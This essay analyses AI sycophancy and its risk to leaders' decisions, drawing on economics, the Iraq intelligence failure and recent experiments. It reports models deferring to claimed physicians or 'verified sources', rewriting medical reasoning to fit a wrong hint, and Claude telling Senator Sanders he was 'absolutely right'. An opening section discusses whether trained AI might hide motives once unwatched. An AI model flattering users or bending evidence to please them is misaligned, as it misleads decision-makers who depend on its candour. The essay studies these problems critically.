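In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares AI safety with aviation safety while criticising *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development once systems are highly capable and use them for alignment research before continuing. Decker writes that no grand theory explains why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, regulators mandate engine inspections, and they deal with the next problem when it appears. He adds that engineers don't have to wait for a crash, because they also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for deviations. But they can't work on the safety of flying saucers, because none exist, and he thinks the same is true of AI systems nobody has built.

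Decker also thinks a well-aligned system is simply a capable one. Developers train a model to do what they want, and he sees no deep difference between teaching it to write working code and teaching it not to kill people. He expects AI systems to do much of the work of monitoring one another. He believes that if AI did destroy or enslave humanity, it would be because humans directed it to. That belief is closer to the concern about sycophancy than his optimism suggests, since a model that endorses a reckless order is doing what a human wants.

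The main reply to Decker in 2026 was a thought experiment about whether his method would work on a person. Slow-witted demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing both. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, each stronger than they are, and expect to control the copies in the same way. The man can see that his good behaviour under threat is little evidence of what he will do once the threat is gone. The reply places AI systems somewhere between people and aircraft, and cites the Hugging Face attack as behaviour with no parallel in aviation. Defenders of *AI 2040* add that the proposed pause would come when capable systems already exist, so researchers would have something to test.

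The exchange is about systems that might have hidden motives of their own. If sycophancy has no goal behind it, the thought experiment doesn't apply to it directly, and metal fatigue is a better comparison for sycophancy than for scheming. OpenAI repaired a fault of this kind when it quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Part of the reply still applies, because trainers who penalise a behaviour can't be sure what the system learns from it. A developer who penalises gushing praise might get a model that is more candid, or one that agrees in a soberer tone. Users complained about GPT-4o because its flattery was obvious, but few people would complain about the minister's assessment, which calls her plan "firm but measured" and lists some risks.

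The larger difficulty is that leaders' decisions provide far less feedback than aviation gets from its flights. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, published on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against building superintelligence, puts US traffic at over 44,000 flights a day, or about 16 million a year. It also cites an average of about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades and reports on single accidents that run to nearly 200 pages. In the earlier estimate, leaders made 200 major decisions a year with a model's help. At that rate, they would need about 80,000 years to make as many decisions as there are US flights in one year.

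Investigators who waited for outcomes would struggle to detect the problem. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 65% in the earlier example, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, they would need about 1,470 flawed plans from leaders who used the model and as many from leaders who didn't. At 20 such plans a year in total, collecting them would take nearly 150 years. Investigators would also need to know which plans were flawed, and a leader whose plan fails can always blame the enemy or bad luck.

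Decker can answer that engineers don't learn only from crashes, and he is largely right. A developer can submit the border plan thousands of times, sometimes as the user's idea and sometimes as a rival's, without needing a war or an agreed correct answer. Such tests would allow developers to find and reduce sycophancy. They wouldn't reveal how much the remaining sycophancy alters what ministers do, and that effect would have to be small for sycophancy to count as an ordinary error.

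### Why people already tell leaders what they want to hear

Economists have explained flattery without assuming that anyone is vain or stupid. In Prendergast (1993), *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, workers conform to their supervisors' opinions because firms judge them subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know a number that she can only roughly estimate, and an employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by comparing their estimates, so she pays him more the closer his is to hers.

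This works well as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. His best guess at her estimate is then his own honest estimate, and working harder brings him closer to both the truth and the reward. But if he can find out her opinion, he can earn the reward by repeating it to her.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. The minister wants to know how many days the neighbouring state would need to mobilise. An official's research suggests 10 days, and he hears that she believes it is about 30. Suppose the variance of his error, a measure of its typical size, is 1, that of hers is 4, and the rumour about her view adds another 1. An honest official would give the rumour some weight, since her view contains information. Its total error variance as evidence about the truth is 5, so it gets one-fifth of the weight of his own research:

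honest report = (5/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 30) = 13.3 days

If he wants to come as close as possible to her estimate, the weights are reversed. The rumour is now the better guide, with an error variance of 1, while his own research differs from her estimate with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5:

rewarded report = (1/6 × 10) + (5/6 × 30) = 26.7 days

The reward has doubled the official's figure from 13.3 days to 26.7, and the minister may take his report as confirmation of her view. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay entirely to keep its workers honest, even though this gives them less reason to work hard. The desire to conform also tends to make decision-making more centralised.

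On this account, a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the last moment. *Why Yes Men* objects that most bosses who have yes-men make their views clear. It suggests they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even chief executives have investors to impress. A minister who brings a model's endorsement to cabinet could have a similar motive. She may want support she can show to others more than she wants advice, and the endorsement could then affect the cabinet's decision even if it doesn't affect her own beliefs.

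The parallel with RLHF is close. A rater with a rough idea of the right answer scores replies partly by how well they match it, and where nobody can check the answer, the model learns to match the rater's idea. The model also has an easier task than the official because the minister tells it in the prompt what she thinks, which the official has to find out for himself.

Flattery can arise even without a boss who sets rewards. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) model news outlets whose customers can't directly tell how good an outlet is. When a report fits a rational customer's beliefs, she infers that the source is probably reliable. Outlets that want a reputation for accuracy therefore slant their reports towards what customers already believe. This can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

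Suppose a minister is 80% sure that a neighbouring country will back down. She consults a source that she thinks is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right half the time). A good source would predict that the country will back down with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with a probability of 0.5. If the source predicts that the country will back down, her belief that the source is good rises from 50% to 60%. If it predicts that the country will stand firm, her belief falls to 34%. Her reasoning is correct, but it gives a source that benefits from her trust a reason to predict that the country will back down, whatever the evidence.

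Later evidence changes this. Once the minister finds out what the neighbour did, she will be 64% confident in a source that was right and 17% confident in one that was wrong. A source that is 70% sure the neighbour will stand firm can expect a rating of about 50% for saying so and 31% for flattering her, so honesty serves it better. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when customers receive independent evidence of the truth. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a summary of their work, lists competition as another important influence on bias. Competition among AI companies may help less if they train their models in similar ways and customers choose the one whose answers sound most sensible.

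The economist Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He sees the real problem in government, which faces little or no such pressure. Block takes a strongly free-market view and may overrate how quickly markets punish flattery. But if he is even partly right, a bank should discover a sycophantic adviser sooner than a defence ministry would, and the correction that sceptics rely on is weakest for military decisions.

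### The intelligence on Iraqi weapons before 2003

The 2003 Iraq War is the best-known modern case of a government acting on wrong advice that suited its leaders, and it involved no AI. The United States went to war largely because it believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing nuclear ones. In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about these weapons (Belfer Center, *Iraq WMD Commission*, 2005).

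Neither of the two main American inquiries found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence of attempts to "coerce, influence or pressure analysts" (quoted in PBS, 2004). But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, the committee's Republicans noted that no analyst had reported any pressure, while its Democrats said there was ample evidence of intimidation. The Silberman-Robb commission also found no evidence of pressure, but added that analysts "worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom" (quoted by the Arms Control Association).

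Some details in the commission's report fit this description. A critical commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes the commission's remark that the president's daily intelligence reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep "the First Customer" interested. The Department of Energy had concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, and a senior intelligence officer told the commission that this position had "made sense politically".

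Both inquiries left out part of the question. The commission stated that it was "not authorized to investigate" how policymakers had used the intelligence. Media Matters (2006), a left-leaning media watchdog, pointed out this limit when a columnist claimed the report had cleared President Bush of lying. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee postponed until a second phase its examination of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence.

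The economic models help explain how the analysts could have leaned towards their leaders' views without being pressured. An official can shade his report to match his superior's opinion without receiving any order or threat, and might truthfully tell an inquiry that he received none. The absence of complaints from analysts is therefore good evidence against crude coercion but much weaker evidence against conformity. Even so, conformity may not have caused the error, since analysts can also honestly misread poor evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the shift in the agencies' judgements in the October 2002 intelligence estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers' views.

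A sceptic could point to Iraq as evidence that governments can make errors of this size without sycophantic AI. The case also shows how hard it is to tell whether flawed advice changed a decision. Before the October estimate was complete, Vice President Dick Cheney had already said that Iraq possessed chemical weapons, and Congress, not the White House, had requested the estimate. The Arms Control Association considered it unclear how far the estimate had influenced the administration's judgements. It may have mattered more to Congress. PBS quoted a senator as saying that Congress would not have authorised the war had it known the truth. Flawed advice can therefore change one decision-maker's choice even if another would have made the same choice without it.

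### How a model differs from a human yes-man

Even governments full of yes-men contain people who object. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and the bureau dissented from the October estimate. Its head, Carl Ford, told the commission that he had raised the possibility that Iraq had not done so with senior administration officials before the invasion. The objection didn't stop the war, but it reached people who could have acted on it, and later investigators could read the written dissent. An official may also resign over a decision or warn a legislator about it, since conscience and concern for reputation sometimes conflict with the wish to please a superior. A model that has learned to agree has no such restraint unless its developers train one in.

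On the other hand, a minister can punish an official for bad news, but a model has no job or promotion to lose by annoying her in one conversation. Developers could in principle train it to be franker than any subordinate would dare to be. Human advisers' incentives are difficult to redesign, so this is an advantage for models, but whether they have it in practice depends on what developers choose to reward.

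A model is also available at any hour, before the minister has spoken to anyone else, whereas a human flatterer has limited time with her. She can put every early idea to the model, including those she would have been embarrassed to show her staff, and it may have agreed with a plan several times before her officials see it. Some of those early conversations may also expose a weak idea before it goes any further.

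The most important difference may be that a model seems impartial. The minister knows why an ambitious aide praises her plans, and she can allow for it. If she starts out 60% confident in a plan and hears praise from an aide who praises everything, she should remain 60% confident. Suppose she then asks a model that she believes to be neutral and right three times out of four. Its agreement should raise her confidence to

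(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.82

If the model would have agreed with any plan she gave it, its endorsement was worth no more than the aide's, and her 22-percentage-point gain in confidence was unjustified. The error comes from her belief about the adviser, so it would shrink as leaders learned that models tend to agree with them. PLA Daily was already warning Chinese officers about this in June 2026. An officer who took the warning seriously would discount a model's praise and have good reason to consider its objections carefully.

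## Whether models defer more to experts and people of high status

A leader who wants to discount a model's praise needs to know whether some of it is due to her position. If models flatter ministers more than clerks, tests on ordinary users understate the danger to ministers. Extra deference to status or expertise is hard to measure because an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model would be wrong to ignore it.

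### How far a model should move

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 70% sure that the answer is A. The user says it is B. If users like this one are right 90% of the time on such questions, Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence gives

P(A) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

and the model should change its answer to B. If such users are right only 55% of the time,

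P(A) = (0.7 × 0.45) / (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55) = 0.66

and it should keep its answer, with slightly less confidence. The model should switch only if the user's reliability exceeds its own confidence, here 70%. This assumes that the user formed her opinion independently. If she got it from an article that the model also learned from, it deserves less weight.

A model is sycophantic when it moves further toward a user's view than the evidence warrants. If its confidence in its own answer dropped to 21% when either user disagreed, that would be correct for the reliable user but 45 points too low for the other. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time by itself, and half of its users are reliable and half are less so. It will be right 72.5% of the time if it always agrees with the user, and 80% of the time if it agrees only with the reliable users and keeps its own answer with the rest.

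A model that defers more to professors than to students may be reasoning well. It is sycophantic if it defers to a title more than the expert's record justifies. Most experiments on this subject can't measure this excess because the researchers attributed only wrong opinions to the experts, so a model that ignored everybody would get a perfect score.

Political rank is also a poorer guide to accuracy than professional rank. A physician's licence is evidence that she knows medicine, whereas a defence minister's title mainly shows what she can order. The minister may have moved from the finance ministry last month, though she has read the intelligence file, which is some reason to trust her judgement.

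### When the user claims to be an expert

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven small language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They put a user's wrong opinion before each question, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Random guessing would have matched it 25% of the time.

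The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, a competent practitioner or an advanced expert. For example, the user might say that they had just started exploring the subject, or that they were known for solving its hardest problems. They report that this changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model, but their full results show a difference of about 7 points in one model, Pythia, which agreed more with experts. The other six models agreed with experts as often as with beginners or slightly less often. By the arithmetic above, these six were reasoning badly, but they weren't favoring experts.

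Larger and more recent models also resisted users who claimed expertise. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, this raised the share of wrong answers by less than one percentage point or slightly lowered it. In two open models, GPT-OSS and Gemma-4, it raised the share by 21 and 15 points, respectively. The experiment didn't test the same opinion without the claim of expertise, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from that claim.

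A model can become less confident without changing its answer. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is 92% sure should drop to 56% when an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees, and it would still give the same answer. These tests could not distinguish that from ignoring the expert. A minister who asked for an assessment might notice the difference, because a less confident model could word its objections more softly.

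### When the opinion belongs to someone else

Wang and colleagues also rewrote their prompts in the third person, so that the model read about an expert and what "they believe". Agreement fell by 13.6 points on average, according to the paper. But expertise now affected how often the four instruction-tuned models agreed with wrong answers.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
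|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

All seven models agreed more often with a user who called himself a beginner than with an expert described in the third person. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that an insistent user moved their models more than a professor did. But when neither the expert nor the beginner was the user, the four models in the two right-hand columns agreed with the expert 6 to 11 points more often. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that models ignore expertise because they fail to represent it internally.

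A later experiment found a much stronger effect of rank. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested three models of eight or nine billion parameters on questions from US medical licensing exams. They added a hint after the answer options saying that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief medical resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer was right. The wrong answer was the same whichever person the hint named.

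The physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The paper reports roughly 60% accuracy without a hint, but it also says the figures cover only questions the models had already answered correctly, which would make the starting point 100% and the fall even larger.

Some of these switches may have been reasonable. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one option and divides the rest evenly among the other three. A physician who is right 85% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, names one of those three. The model should then give her answer a probability of 72% and its original answer 19%. If it had started out 95% sure, it should keep its answer.

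The models seem to have responded to a person's title more than to the knowledge it usually implies. A chief resident has finished medical school and is close to the end of training, so he should know nearly as much as a certified physician. But measurements of the models' internal states grouped him with the students, not with the physician, and the researchers describe the influence of all three lower ranks as similarly weak.

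The models' explanations are more worrying. In one question about a newborn, Qwen correctly linked a caramel-like odour to maple syrup urine disease. When a physician's hint pointed to a different treatment, it attributed the odour to phenylketonuria, a disease with a different smell, so that its reasoning fitted the hint. In another case, Gemma worked out the right laboratory values and then chose an option that contradicted them. The researchers picked these examples for illustration and don't say how common such cases were. Changing the evidence to match a physician's opinion is worse than saying "I would have answered differently, but you are the physician", because the reader gets altered evidence and no sign that the model has deferred.

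### Whether the criticisms of the earlier study succeed

Joswin and colleagues give three reasons why Wang and colleagues missed the effect of authority. One is that the earlier prompts described the user's skill, such as the ability to work independently on common tasks, but never described the user as holding a licence or a post. This criticism is largely fair, although some of the prompts called the user a researcher or a recognised authority.

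They also say that the earlier study assigned subjects at random, so a novice in statistics might be answering a question about quantum computing. The description of the method is ambiguous, since the researchers sampled "the MMLU subject", which could mean the subject of the question. But the published examples include an expert in quantum computing, which isn't one of the 57 MMLU subjects, so at least some of the labels probably didn't match the questions.

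Their remaining objection is that a model may discount what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim to be a professor. The table above supports this explanation of why expertise made no difference when users claimed it in the first person. But it doesn't suggest that models discount users' opinions about the answer, because the models agreed with users more than with anyone else.

The objections are plausible, but the new experiment doesn't establish which of them is right because it changed the titles, the match between expert and subject, and the grammatical person at once. It also used different questions and put the opinion after the question instead of before it. To separate the three proposed causes, researchers would need eight versions of the same prompt, one for each combination. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient model to start with because it appears in both studies.

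The two groups also measured partly different things. The medical experiment measured source deference, which means moving toward a claim because a cited third party holds it. The user in that experiment expresses no opinion for the model to agree with.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer either to a user who claimed expertise or to a "verified source". The source was far more persuasive to four of the eight models. It overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven models, but under 1% in the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro. The researchers also varied the wording for the five open models and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a claim of verification had the most.

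| Model | Added wrong answers, verified source | Added wrong answers, expert user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4 | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Three other open models, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo, showed a smaller gap or none. Trusting a verified source is often sensible. If a source that is right 99% of the time disagrees with a model that is 92% sure of its answer to a two-way question, the model's confidence in that answer should fall to 10%, and it should switch. But these prompts gave no evidence that the source was verified beyond using the word.

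The researchers also looked for the difference inside the open models. They calculated the average change that each cue made to a model's internal state, then subtracted that change while the model was answering. In three models, removing the source's effect reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user's effect reduced it by at most 11 points. Agreement with the user was harder to isolate. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source's effect reduced it by 37 points, about as much as removing the user's effect did.

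These measurements also weaken the claim that models can't distinguish experts from beginners. Wang and colleagues based that claim partly on the similarity between a model's internal states for users of different expertise, which scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The source and user effects that Kumar and Chopra measured were about as similar, at 0.90 to 0.99. Yet removing one had very different results from removing the other, so a small internal difference can have a large effect.

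A leader's opinion can reach a model as the user's own view or as a third party's. If a minister types that she expects the neighbouring state to back down, she is the user. If her aide writes that the minister has determined that the neighbour will back down and asks for options on that basis, or if the model retrieves a memo with her assessment from the ministry's files, she is a third party with an official title. A model trained not to defer to its users could still defer to her in these cases. Nobody has tested this with a minister's opinion, and "the minister believes" may carry less weight with a model than "the verified source".

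### When several authorities agree

Officials often repeat what their minister has said, so a model may read the same opinion several times under different names. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested five eight-billion-parameter models on 285 MMLU questions in which one or two fictional academics endorsed a wrong answer. The models agreed with a single academic 34% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the order of the prompt, and with two academics up to 96% of the time. When the prompt order was the same, adding the second academic raised agreement by about 5 to 25 percentage points.

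Two opinions should count for more than one if they are independent. If a model is 70% sure of A and a person who is right 70% of the time says B, the model's confidence in A should fall to 50%. A second, equally reliable person who reached the same view separately should reduce it to 30%. If the second person is only repeating the first, it should stay at 50%. The experiment gave the models no information about whether the academics had consulted each other. In a ministry, three officials who agree with the minister may only be repeating the minister's opinion.

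Moving the claim within the prompt also changed agreement, by 2.6 to 9.9 points. In the layouts listed in the appendix, the question comes first both times and the claim swaps places with the academic's biography, although the main text describes the change as moving the claim from the start of the prompt to the end. If the appendix is right, a wrong answer was more persuasive when it came after the biography, closer to the point where the model had to respond.

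Nguyen and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the models' answers. In four of the five models, the academic's claim contributed more relative to the biography when the model gave in than when it resisted. This suggests that the credentials influenced the models less than the claim did. But the test can't properly separate the two, because the claim included the words "renowned authority", every academic had an impressive biography, and no student or clerk made the same claim for comparison.

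### When the instructions say whose judgement counts

Barkett's (2026) master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested how status affects deference between models. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated how positive a film review was, then saw the other's rating and could revise their own. When the prompts called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the trainee moved its rating toward the expert's in 59% of trials, while the expert moved toward the trainee's in 24%. When the copies had equal status, one moved toward the other's rating in 44% of trials and the other did so in 43%.

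An earlier pilot gave the models only credentials and descriptions of expertise, and produced a six-point gap that could easily have been chance. The later prompts also specified whose judgement should take precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were mostly following an instruction about how to weigh opinions, and that the credentials had little effect. This fits the weak effect of claimed expertise in the first-person experiments.

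The labels worked less well when GPT-4.1-nano was paired with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. Without labels, each model moved toward the other about 75% of the time. Calling the stronger model senior cut its rate to 37% and left the weaker one's at 78%. Reversing the labels had almost no effect. Barkett suggests that the models have some sense of their relative ability, which a label can't override. This is hard to reconcile with the unlabelled trials, where the stronger model moved toward the other as often as the weaker one did.

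Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. Two copies of the same model will often start with the same rating, and a model can't move toward a partner that already agrees with it. The movement rates in the thesis are shares of all trials, so this initial agreement would lower the rates for identical pairs.

The experiment involves no human user, but a government could easily write similar prompts. A ministry that sets up an assistant for its minister might give it standing instructions that she is the senior decision-maker and that her judgement takes precedence. That is reasonable for decisions that are hers to make, such as whether to move the brigades. But a model might also defer to her prediction that the neighbour will back down, on which her office gives her no special authority.

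### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies involves a real leader whom the model can identify. The experts are invented, anonymous or self-described, so the model has no record by which to judge them. But a model may have been trained on years of a well-known minister's speeches and interviews, so it could predict which answer she wants even when she asks a neutral question. The training data could also show that she has often been wrong about a neighbouring state, which would be a good reason to defer to her less.

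None of these studies follows one person over months of use, and most of the tests consist of a single question. Kumar and Chopra used conversations in which a user keeps asserting something false, but they didn't vary the user's status. When they artificially added the effect that a source's endorsement has inside the model, the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS eventually gave in rose from 39% to 91%. In the two OLMo models and Gemma-4, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Deferring to sources and giving in to users may therefore have a common component in some models, even though the two are partly separable.

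Most of the questions also have known correct answers. Film reviews are more open to interpretation, but rating one between 0 and 1 is still much simpler than giving advice about a border. Researchers could adapt the border plan test described earlier, which needs no correct answer, to measure the effect of rank. They could submit the plan as the work of the minister, a junior official or a retired general, and check how often the model's reply includes the point that the plan works only if the neighbour backs down.

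A test of whether models defer more to a minister than to a junior official would have to control for the minister's better information. If every prompt included the same intelligence file, her access to it would no longer be a reason to trust her more. Her judgement might still be better, but her title shouldn't affect whether the model mentions an obvious gap in a plan.

### A senator's conversation with Claude

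Unlike the experiments, a video from March 2026 shows a real politician asking about policy. In it, US senator Bernie Sanders questions Anthropic's chatbot Claude about AI and privacy. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Bernie Sanders, “I spoke to AI agent Claude”* (2026) notes that Claude replied in its voice mode. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) presented the exchange as a demonstration that chatbots simply agree with their users.

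Rather than a moratorium on new data centres, Claude at first preferred targeted privacy safeguards, which would let development continue. Senator Sanders replied that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such safeguards. According to the transcript in Techdirt, he said that Claude "may be right" about the better approach but that "it ain't going to happen", and asked whether a moratorium therefore made sense. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." It then called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

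Sanders was a senator before and after Claude changed its answer, so his status can't explain the change by itself. His reply added a claim about lobbying and changed the question from which policy was best to what to do if the best one was unavailable. A careful adviser could give a different answer to the new question. His reply also made clear which answer he wanted.

Even so, Claude conceded more than the argument justified when it accepted without question that safeguards had no chance. Companies that can block privacy rules can presumably also spend money to block a moratorium, so the lobbying argument weakens the case for both policies. Claude doesn't raise this in the passages the press quoted. IBTimes UK observed that the exchange matched, almost word for word, what Sanders had been arguing in the Senate for months.

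In an informal replay, someone gave two Claude models the same conversation up to that question, three times each. All six replies moved toward a moratorium, but none called the earlier answer naive. The change of position therefore seems fairly reliable, while the self-criticism may have been due to chance or to the voice version. The replay didn't vary the argument or the speaker.

A proper test would give Claude the same argument about lobbying many times, with and without the senator's title. It would also include a senator who opposes a moratorium for an equally good reason, such as that rival countries would keep building. If Claude told both senators they were absolutely right, the cause would be sycophancy rather than the strength of the argument. The test could then show whether Claude treated an ordinary citizen the same way.

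### Why equal sycophancy would still matter for leaders

The evidence that models favour high-status people is strongest for third parties with recognised titles, and weak for users who claim expertise. No study has found that a model flatters a user more because she holds political office. But sycophancy could contribute to a disaster even if models don't favour high-status people.

Suppose a model endorses 60% of the badly flawed plans that anyone gives it. An extra 11 points for leaders, about the largest effect of expertise in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, would raise this to 71%, or about 18% more endorsements. That increase is modest compared with the difference in what people can do with an endorsement. A minister can take an endorsed plan to move two brigades straight to cabinet, while a clerk, who commands no troops, would have to convince several superiors.

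A minister may also hear fewer objections from other people than a clerk does. The clerk's manager will readily correct him, but officials often tell a minister what she already believes, for reasons economists have described. The same amount of agreement from a model could therefore be a larger share of the advice she receives than of the clerk's, unless her officials are unusually frank.

If models treat everyone alike, tests on ordinary users reveal more about how models will behave with leaders. Without recruiting ministers or imitating them, a developer could measure how often a model endorses a flawed plan and expect a similar rate in a cabinet office. It would be harder to predict how a minister would respond to the model than how the model would behave.

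## Whether agreement changes what capable people believe and decide

Suppose the defence minister is again 60% confident in her plan, but now treats each endorsement from the model as an independent judgment that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each endorsement multiplies her odds by four, so one raises her confidence to 86% and three raise it to 99%. If the model would have agreed with whatever she proposed, she should still be at 60%. Even a candid model would not justify 99%, because three answers from one model share whatever mistakes it picked up in training.

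A minister who has heard that models flatter, but isn't sure whether this one does, should end up somewhere in between. The middle column of the table is for a minister who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model agrees with everything, and that otherwise each answer is independent.

| Endorsements | She trusts the model fully | She thinks it may always agree | She knows it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
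| 1 | 86% | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 99% | 69% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 62% | 60% |

One endorsement mildly supports the plan, but ten in a row mostly suggest that the model never objects. If the decision-maker only half trusts the model, an objection from it should still lower her confidence in the plan to 27%, just as an objection from a fully trusted model would.

Whether extra confidence changes her decision depends on how sure she needs to be. If she would move the brigades on anything better than an even chance, she would have gone ahead at 60% anyway. If she wants to be 75% sure, one endorsement taken at face value is enough for her to send them to the border. Few people do this arithmetic, so we need experiments to find out how much weight they give to a model's agreement.

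### What approval did to people in a quarrel

Myra Cheng, who also led the ELEPHANT study, and her colleagues ran a large set of experiments for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models approve of what users do. Four were commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

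On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. The paper doesn't make clear whether this means 48 percentage points higher (87%) or 48% above the human rate (58%). The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, choosing only posts whose author the forum had blamed. The models sided with the author in 51% of these. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

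The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model clearly approved or disapproved in only about 29% of its replies to the advice questions and 22% of those about harmful acts. A model that mostly stayed neutral could therefore have a high rate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, each person imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received approval and those who received criticism.

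| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

People also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Yet people rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

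One of the experiments varied tone separately from content, with half of the replies warm and informal and half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on whether they would make amends, but approval had a large effect on both. A minister would therefore gain little from a drier style if the assistant still agreed with her.

People trusted a reply more when they were told a human had written it than when they thought it came from an AI system, but its approval swayed them just as much either way. They were more easily swayed if they thought the adviser was objective, and they often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This looks much like the minister's mistake of taking the model for an independent judge. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, much as the assessment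 of the border plan left out what the neighbour might do.

The main limitation is that these experiments had no neutral group. Everyone received either approval or criticism, because the team found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point difference in people's sense of being right after the live chat could therefore have come from approval raising it, criticism lowering it, or both. The results are a reasonable guide to what happens when a flatterer replaces a frank adviser, but a much weaker guide to how a flatterer affects a minister who would otherwise have consulted nobody.

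The effect was also smallest when people discussed their own lives. They may have held firmer views about a quarrel they had actually been in. If so, a minister who has defended a plan for months might be even harder to sway. But the live chat differed from the other experiments in several ways, any of which could explain the smaller effect.

### How true examples can mislead

The replies in those experiments offered opinions, but a model can also agree with someone by choosing which facts to show her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses this kind of sycophancy and is the source of the Princeton finding about confidence that Defense One cited.

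The argument starts with a person who has a hypothesis and asks a chatbot for evidence. An impartial chatbot draws its examples from the world, so over time the examples favour whatever is true. A sycophantic one draws them from what her hypothesis predicts, so it would supply similar examples even if she were wrong. If she takes them for a fair sample, each one makes her more confident, so she can be misled even without any confirmation bias of her own.

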